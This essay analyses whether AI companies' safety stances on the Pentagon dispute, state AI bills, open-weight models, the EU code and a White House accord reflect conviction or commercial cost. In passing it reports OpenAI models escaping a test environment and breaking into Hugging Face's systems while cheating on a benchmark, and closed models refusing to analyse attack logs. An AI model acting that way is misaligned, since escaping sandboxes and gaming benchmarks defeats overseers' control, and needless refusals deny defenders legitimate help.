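The most prominent person to leave in 2026 was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which models learn from huge amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic this year because he thought Anthropic was more cautious. In September he left the industry, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

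Four days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had made a similar call in June and Altman had raised the idea in July, so Coxon probably didn't change either company's position.

The July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is also weaker evidence of staff pressure than it first appears, because Amodei signed it himself and its requests were addressed to the government. Employees' politics can also follow their leader's. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2020) found that employees gave almost three times as much money to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. At a company whose founder talks constantly about catastrophe, it is hard to tell whether the staff are persuading the founder or the founder is persuading the staff.

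### Belief or an investment in reputation

A costly stand can also help a company commercially. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, and a company that defies the Pentagon over surveillance may win customers who worry about their own data. It may also be able to hire people for less. Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) found, in experiments on two online job marketplaces, that workers asked for less pay after learning that an employer was socially responsible. AI researchers are in a very different position from online freelancers, but they can be selective about where they work.

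A stand improves a company's reputation only if people hear about it, so a company that cares only about reputation should behave differently in private from one whose leaders also value the stand itself. Suppose a company would lose 30 by taking a stand and gain customers and recruits worth 50 if everyone heard about it. If it cares only about its reputation, it will take the stand in public. If there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone finds out, the expected gain falls to 10 and it won't take the stand. A company whose leaders also value the stand itself at 25 will take it in both cases, since even in private the total expected gain is 35, which is more than the loss of 30.

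The Pentagon dispute comes close to this test. Anthropic had the two restrictions in place for about two years without objection from the military, so keeping them risked little. The months between the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon first asked for their removal, and early the next year, when the press picked up the story, are more useful. Anthropic was already refusing then, at the risk of losing the contract. This is real evidence of belief, but it is not conclusive, because executives know that such disputes tend to leak and that their own staff may hear about them.

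The later and much more expensive refusal is weaker evidence of motive, because even a cynical company would have had a reason to refuse. By February the whole industry was watching, and giving in to a public threat would have ruined the reputation such a company had been building. Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for "public relations". Amodei did publish an essay and give a newspaper interview about the same issues during the talks, but a sincere company might have done that too.

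Amodei also points out that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This doesn't show whether belief or commercial interest drove the decision either, since the cutoff fits the company's public campaign against China's access to advanced AI and also denies a useful tool to its Chinese competitors.

Better evidence of a company's sincerity would be a large sacrifice that it never advertised and that outsiders discovered only by accident, or one that annoyed the customers and researchers it most wanted to impress. No AI company has clearly provided either. The congressional subpoenas that WilmerHale expects in 2027 could uncover an unadvertised sacrifice. Coxon's resignation is fairly good evidence of one person's belief, because he gave up a career at the companies that would pay him most, but a company can't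 quit the industry to prove its sincerity without giving up its AI business.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, but public shareholders can't outvote its founders on most matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on those matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, so they can't force Anthropic to change its position on chip exports, though they can still object as suppliers.

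These rules protect the founders' beliefs better than any particular safety commitment. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outsiders could do little if the founders changed their minds about a pledge. The founders' control isn't permanent, because the special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in Fortune.

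Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives them a legal defense if they sacrifice profit for safety, but it doesn't oblige them to do so in any given case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and courts give directors wide discretion. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps said the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

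Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without votes. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing and will need more. If taking a stand lowers the share price, Anthropic will have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. The founders also have personal reasons to care about the price. Each owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave 48 million. A $10 fall in the share price would cost each founder about $480 million and the causes they support four times as much.

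Sharma (2026) asks in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* whether the authority to pause a release would last if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic had reason to understate this to investors and has reason to overstate it when hiring researchers.

Anthropic's stock market listing could make some of its commitments last longer. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, so quietly breaking a public safety pledge has become riskier. But the risk of lawsuits, like the threat of subpoenas, also gives Anthropic a reason to promise less.

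Staff may find it easier to leave once they can sell their shares, but those who stay will see how each stand that costs the company money affects their savings. Staff also have more bargaining power when they are hard to replace. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". As Claude does more of that work, Anthropic will lose less when a researcher quits in protest.

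## Do positions follow costs or convictions? State bills and open-weight models

State AI bills allow a fairer comparison than the Pentagon dispute, because several companies respond to the same text and outsiders can roughly estimate what it would cost each of them. The Pentagon dispute was one decision, made under threat, and each company negotiated its own contract. If companies act on commercial interest, they should oppose bills that add to their duties or liability and support bills that reduce them. If they act on their leaders' beliefs, some should back bills that cost them money, and companies with similar costs may disagree.

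Disagreements between OpenAI and Anthropic are especially useful for testing whether positions follow costs or convictions, because both companies mainly sell access to closed models and would pay about the same for an outside audit.

### The bills and who backed them

California's legislature passed the first major state bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted less demanding laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals failed while those resembling companies' existing practices became law.

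The enacted laws place their main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. That exempts startups and universities from those duties.

| Bill | Main duties | Threshold | Penalties | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety tests, a way to shut models down, incident reports within 72 hours | 10²⁶ calculations costing over $100 million | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | Musk; Anthropic, with doubts | Google, Meta, OpenAI, trade groups |
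| California SB 53 (2025, law) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | 10²⁶ calculations, $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | Anthropic | OpenAI, Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, law) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic (final text) | CCIA, AI Alliance, Tech:NYC (early text); OpenAI sought California's terms |
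| Illinois SB 3444 (2026, proposed) | Published safety plan, in return for a liability shield | Shield covers disasters with 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None for breaking the plan | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Illinois SB 3261 (2026, proposed) | Safety and child protection plan, incident reports | Reports cover risks of 50 deaths or serious injuries | Liability for severe harm to children | Anthropic | – |
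| Illinois SB 315 (2026, law) | Safety framework, yearly outside audit, incident reports | Heavy computation, $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic, OpenAI | – |
| Massachusetts, lighter text (2026) | Safety rules without regular independent testing | Large developers | No civil penalties | OpenAI | – |
| Massachusetts, Senate text (2026, pending) | Risk report every 180 days, yearly audit, independent evaluation every 120 days | $500 million revenue | Up to $3 million | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google |

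Google, Amazon and Microsoft let industry associations voice much of the public opposition. All three belonged to Tech:NYC when it opposed the RAISE Act. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* named the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction only after the legislature passed it.

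### Anthropic and Musk on SB 1047

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers and on companies that rent out computing clusters, and it would have let the state attorney general sue. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as one would expect given the costs they would have faced.

Anthropic registered a "support if amended" position in July 2024. It asked legislators to narrow the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed agency. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, revised it partly on Anthropic's advice, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). On August 21, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this".

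That letter fell short of an endorsement, though many people took it as one. The amendments Anthropic asked for also lowered its own costs, which fits the commercial view. The letter itself fits less well, because even a weakened bill would have cost Anthropic more than no bill. But executives confident that the bill would prevent a catastrophe would surely have endorsed it without reservations. Anthropic may have been unsure whether this bill was the right one, or it may have wanted to avoid offending either side.

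Elon Musk posted that California should "probably" pass the bill. xAI was about a year old and had little revenue, so a fixed compliance cost would have burdened it more than Google or Meta. Musk was also suing OpenAI, which the bill would have covered, but a desire to raise a rival's costs is a poor explanation for his support because xAI's own costs would have risen by a larger share. Belief is the better explanation, since Musk had called for AI regulation for many years. Still, the endorsement was a social media post, and xAI never had to comply with the bill because Newsom vetoed it a month later.

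### Endorsing what a company already does

In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic cited its own safety policy and the reports it publishes with its models as examples of what the bill required, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, so a skeptic can reasonably say that it gave up nothing by backing the bill.

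Judging by the figures in CSIS's report, the law might not even have covered Anthropic. The report cites a public count from May 2026 of only three models above the 10²⁶ threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But such counts are incomplete because companies often keep their training figures secret. Anthropic evidently expected to be covered, since Anthropic (2025) described the bill as governing systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

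Endorsing a rule that a company already follows has a cost, because the company loses the freedom to stop. Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on safety work that a new law would require, and the law adds $1 million a year in paperwork. If there is a 25 percent chance in any year that the developer would want to drop the work, the freedom to drop it is worth 0.25 × 30 = $7.5 million a year, and the law costs the developer $8.5 million a year in total. The law would cost $1 million a year for a developer certain to continue the work and $31 million for a rival that does none of it.

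So an endorsement like this is modest evidence that a company expects to keep its practices. A company that wanted to impose $31 million in costs on a rival would make the same endorsement, though most of Anthropic's large competitors already published safety frameworks too.

OpenAI was one of them, so SB 53 would have cost it roughly as little as it cost Anthropic. Yet OpenAI objected and asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or agreed to federal testing, which would have spared it a separate set of state rules. The difference in the two companies' direct costs is too small to explain why they disagreed.

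The RAISE Act shows less clearly whether costs or convictions drive companies' positions. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticized an early version, which required outside audits and had no $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic backed the final version, which used California's thresholds and dropped the audits. OpenAI had pressed New York's governor to align the bill with California's law, according to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026). Both companies accepted a law that required little they weren't already doing.

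### A liability shield and an audit law in Illinois

SB 3444 is a better test because it would have benefited both companies. A developer that had published a safety plan would not have been liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the protection would have extended to disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

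The conditions for the shield were easy to meet. A developer could comply by following recognized outside rules such as the EU code, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU code and both had federal testing agreements, so each would probably have had to do little more to qualify. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

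Anthropic's opposition is especially hard to explain by cost, because the shield is worth more to a company that thinks disasters are likely. Suppose a disaster would lead to a $10 billion judgment. The shield would be worth $10 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000, and $200 million if it were 1 in 50. Dario Amodei warns about catastrophes more than most chief executives do. If he believed those warnings and cared only about Anthropic's finances, he should have wanted the shield more than OpenAI did.

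Two other explanations are plausible. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so opposing it carried little risk and earned good publicity. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may also want to keep liability in place because it expects those rivals to pay most of the damages. This second explanation still requires Anthropic's leaders to believe that its precautions work.

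OpenAI's position doesn't prove it was cynical, either. It argued that the bill would reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and someone could sincerely worry that unlimited liability would keep useful products off the market. But in interviews with Munis, law professor Anat Lior said that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI, and Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

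Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. This is weaker evidence of conviction because most of the new liability would have fallen on competitors. Anthropic restricts its consumer app to adults, while OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT.

The two companies then agreed on a third bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of large developers' safety plans. The requirements begin in 2028.

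OpenAI had a strategic reason to accept that expense. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its policy chief, Lehane (2026), called for "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until they create a national standard. A company that supports a moderate law in one state can offer it as a model to the next. OpenAI did this in Massachusetts six weeks later.

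### Two texts in Massachusetts

In October 2025, a Massachusetts committee approved a bill that was about as lenient as California's law and left outside audits optional. In July 2026, the state Senate attached a much stricter version to a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a large developer to publish a report every 180 days on the catastrophic risks posed by its models, including unreleased models much more capable than any it sells. The developer would also need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework and, at least every 120 days, an independent evaluation of the models themselves. The evaluators would assess how well the models can automate AI research and state publicly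 whether they disagreed with the company's conclusions. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of the bill before the Senate vote. Anthropic backed one that required independent testing every six months and included civil penalties. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed one with neither, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The Senate then shortened the testing interval to 120 days, and Anthropic still supported the bill. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Politico, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore." A year earlier, Anthropic had proposed a framework that CSIS ranks among the lightest it examined.

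OpenAI wrote to lawmakers on August 18 and 19, asking them to copy Illinois instead (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, 2026). It warned that "fragmented oversight" would have an "unhappy result" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Google opposed the Senate's text too.

OpenAI also argued that such frequent reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026). The amendment schedules evaluations by calendar date and doesn't require companies to wait for the results before releasing a model. The state also could not halt development because of a bad result. But evaluators would need access to the company's best models and answers from its staff, which could be a real distraction for a company that releases models every few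 weeks.

The money matters less. If each evaluation cost $5 million, three a year would cost $15 million. That is 3 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.02 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. In early 2025, when Anthropic's revenue ran at about $1 billion a year, $15 million would have been 1.5 percent. Growth may help explain why Anthropic became willing to accept stricter rules. But OpenAI objected even though it also has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

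A company preparing to sell shares might worry more about evaluators who publicly contradict its account of its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares that summer, but OpenAI had more to fear. In July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic may have expected to compare well with OpenAI. Each company would then have had a commercial reason for its position, so their positions on the Massachusetts bill are weaker evidence of what they believe than their positions on the Illinois shield.

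The House version of the package has no rules for frontier developers. A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30, and the whole package dies unless the chambers pass a final text by January 5, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

### How many positions cost predicts

Under the simplest cost rule, a company opposes any bill that adds to its duties or liability and supports any bill that reduces them. Excluding trade groups, the table contains 18 positions that companies or their leaders took, and the rule predicts 8 of them.

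| | Positions | Predicted by cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 |
| Google | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 |
| Musk | 1 | 0 |

A more flexible rule explains more of the positions. If a company may back a mild bill to head off a stricter one, OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits and for the lighter Massachusetts text fits, and the total rises to 10 of 18. If rules that a company already follows count as no burden, Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also fits, which brings the total to 12. A motive to raise rivals' costs can account for the position on SB 3261, bringing it to 13. The five positions still unexplained are Musk's support for SB 1047 and Anthropic's positions on SB 1047, the liability shield, the Illinois audits and the Massachusetts evaluations.

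Each of these additions is plausible, but each makes the cost view harder to refute. Someone could ignore the bills' contents, guess that Anthropic would favor safety duties and everyone else would oppose them, and get 15 of the 18 right. That guess benefits from hindsight and explains nothing by itself, but its accuracy suggests that some lasting difference between the companies matters more than the cost of any particular bill. Their leaders' beliefs are an obvious candidate.

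But the 18 positions aren't independent. Anthropic's seven probably come from a single policy set by a few people, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to eighteen. The count also excludes companies that stayed silent or lobbied only in private.

### The dispute over open weights

The state bills mostly concern what a developer must spend, while the open-weight dispute concerned the prices it could charge, which matter far more to its profits.

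In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones. The Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models. Before any public letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios. OpenAI said it wanted open models within a "national framework" but didn't explain how that would work. It also warned against distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

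Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a job that costs it $4 in computing. If customers can use an open model that does the job almost as well for $6, the closed developer may have to match that price, which would cut its profit from $6 to $2. Nvidia sells chips for the job whichever model customers use. It has a further reason to want open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Replit, which builds coding products on other companies' models, would pay less for its main input.

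The signers of the July 24 letter opposed early restrictions and also asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing and to fund shared datasets and testing tools. They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that governments could act against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign without dropping its complaints about Chinese companies.

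None of the original 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signers. The full list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, but not Anthropic. Amazon's signature undermines the earlier theory that its stake in Anthropic was keeping it off the list. Google and Nvidia, which have also invested in Anthropic, signed too.

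Amodei replied in a July 27 post for Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments or terrorists. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

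Amodei opposed a ban even though he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. His three requests, however, would provide much of the same protection. The first two, like the chip bills that Anthropic supported, would slow its Chinese competitors. The third, testing, would apply to everyone, but open-weight developers would find it harder to pass because users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. Amodei pointed to research that might solve this problem. He also said he had held these positions for years, and they fit the commercial view and the belief view about equally well.

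The two sides also disagreed about a factual question, whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The letter's signers argued that defenders need open models they can inspect and run themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, closed commercial models refused on security grounds to analyze the company's attack logs, so it used open ones, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amodei thought that broad access could just as easily help attackers, especially in biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Both could be right about their own examples. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle the question, while the signers wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

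Cost predicts the choices of five of the eight main companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had good commercial reasons to sign, and Anthropic had good commercial reasons to refuse. The prediction for Google and xAI is unclear, since both sell closed models but have also published open ones, and Google rents out computers that can run anybody's models. Cost clearly fails to predict OpenAI's signature. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as left alone in defending a business model that all three closed-model companies still depend on.

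Forlini suggested that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing its newest model in June. That worry is a sensible commercial motive, but it should have applied even more strongly to Anthropic, because the government's export controls had taken its newest models offline.

OpenAI's choice is easier to explain by how little the letter required. Signing didn't oblige OpenAI to publish any weights or change any prices. Refusing would have put it beside Anthropic, against many of the developers who buy its products and against David Sacks, a White House adviser who had championed open models. OpenAI could sign and still lobby for a national framework that burdened open-weight developers, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will support when officials write rules.

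## What separates signers from holdouts? The EU code and the White House accord

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both texts are voluntary and cover the risks of the most capable models. But companies can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, which already binds them, while the accord is not backed by a comparable federal law.

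| Company | EU code | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Signed one chapter of three | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Attended, did not sign |

Five of these eight companies treated the two texts differently. Meta, xAI and Nvidia went further with the accord than with the code. Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite, which is harder to explain because the accord looks much less demanding.

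### What signing the code buys

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code. Over about a year they heard from more than 1,400 participants, including AI companies, academics and rightsholders, and received more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The code has three chapters:

- Transparency: a standard form on which a company documents its model.
- Copyright: practical ways to set up the policy on EU copyright law that the AI Act requires.
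- Safety and Security: methods for managing "systemic risks", meaning risks from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

The AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the code. Signing changes how the company proves that it complies. A signer can point to the code, and the European Commission then focuses on whether the company is following it. A holdout must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that holdouts compare their measures with the code's, one by one, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi's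 *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that signers could also expect smaller fines.

The commitment is fairly loose. A company that opts out of a chapter loses only the benefits of that chapter, and any signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office also promised to assume during the first year that signatories who had not yet carried out every measure were acting in good faith.

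Suppose a company has $100 billion in annual revenue, so the maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be $3 billion. Meeting the Act's requirements in its own way would cost $20 million a year, and using the code's methods would cost $40 million a year. The company estimates its yearly chance of getting the maximum fine at 0.5 percent if it signs and 1 percent if it doesn't.

| $ million a year | Signs | Stays out |
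| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting the Act's requirements | 40 | 20 |
| Explaining its own methods and answering extra requests | 0 | 10 |
| Expected fines | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 60 |

This company should sign, but the margin is small. Staying out would be cheaper if the code's methods cost $46 million instead of $40 million. It would also be cheaper if the chance of a fine halved whether or not the company signed, perhaps because the US government had pressed Brussels to be lenient with American companies. Signing would then cost $47.5 million and staying out $45 million. So companies facing the same law could reasonably choose differently, even if all of them intended to obey it.

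### Who signed and who didn't

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories on August 1, 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code. Besides the five in the table above, they included IBM, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. The Commission listed xAI separately because it had signed only one chapter.

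In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By its August 1 update, the day before fines became possible, eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer on the list. One new firm had joined, and no large AI company had left. The list includes no reason for the eight firms' absence. They may have withdrawn to avoid scrutiny, or the Commission may have removed firms that don't provide general-purpose models.

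Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainties and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. If that were plainly true, Meta would have had little reason to refuse, since refusing would have meant extra paperwork and more scrutiny without avoiding any work. But the two sides may have had different ideas of what counts as a new obligation. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but how they should do so is open to argument, and the code sets out specific methods. The Commission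 can see those methods as one way of doing what the law already requires, while a company that would have chosen cheaper ones can see them as new burdens. By staying out, Meta kept more freedom to argue for its own reading of the Act.

The code may also have appealed less to Meta because it publishes open-weight models, which it can't easily monitor or recall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral publishes open-weight models too and signed all three chapters.

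xAI signed the safety chapter and objected publicly to the rest, especially the copyright rules. That choice fits Elon Musk's long record of warning about dangerous AI, and it is some evidence of belief, since the safety chapter covers the most difficult duties. But xAI had to meet those duties under the Act anyway. A company that trains its models on huge amounts of other people's text and images also has an obvious commercial reason to avoid promises about copyright.

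Nvidia's absence probably means less, because the code matters less to a chipmaker's business than to OpenAI's or Google's.

### Since enforcement began

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They let it demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model taken off the market and impose fines. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year, which would make its maximum fine about $2 billion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the broadest that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

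In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and describes its formal powers as a backup for when talks aren't enough.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and who has seen the process from their side, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters some other way. If he is right, refusing to sign gave Meta less independence than it may have hoped for, because officials will judge its methods against the code anyway.

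Signing hasn't protected companies from difficult questions either. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

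xAI's signature on the safety chapter was no help under other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Musk's social network X over the Grok chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) noted that this investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms.

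Meta still hadn't signed when enforcement began. Models released before August 2025, including its Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply, so Meta may not yet have faced all the consequences of refusing. The AI Office is also small. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety that July. In November, researchers and civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

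Four months is too short to tell whether signers get the easier treatment the Commission promised. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Political pressure could narrow the gap between how signers and holdouts are treated. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If the threat makes officials reluctant to fine any American company, it will benefit both the American signers and Meta, which didn't sign.

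### The White House accord

The accord took days to write. The idea came from a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed Zuckerberg's role to Politico, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

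Trump hosted the executives at the White House on September 29. Six companies signed, and Trump added his own signature. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described in detail:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
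- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The part about breaking into computer systems came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

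A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and the original text had no deadlines. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. On the same day he promised that the government would not limit AI development.

Outside experts disagreed about the accord's value. The engineering professor Shri Narayanan thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps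 or had previously promised them. Dario Amodei, who had joined other AI leaders in calling for a slower pace 17 days earlier, signed for Anthropic but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Also on September 29, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. The accord may have given them an alternative to point to, but the bill was unlikely to become law anyway while the president opposed restrictions on AI.

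Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Their reasons for not signing aren't clear. The lunch had 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026), and most of them didn't sign. But Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models, and Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to".

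### The December deadlines

In early December the six signatories agreed on dates with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed the commitments:

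| Deadline | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
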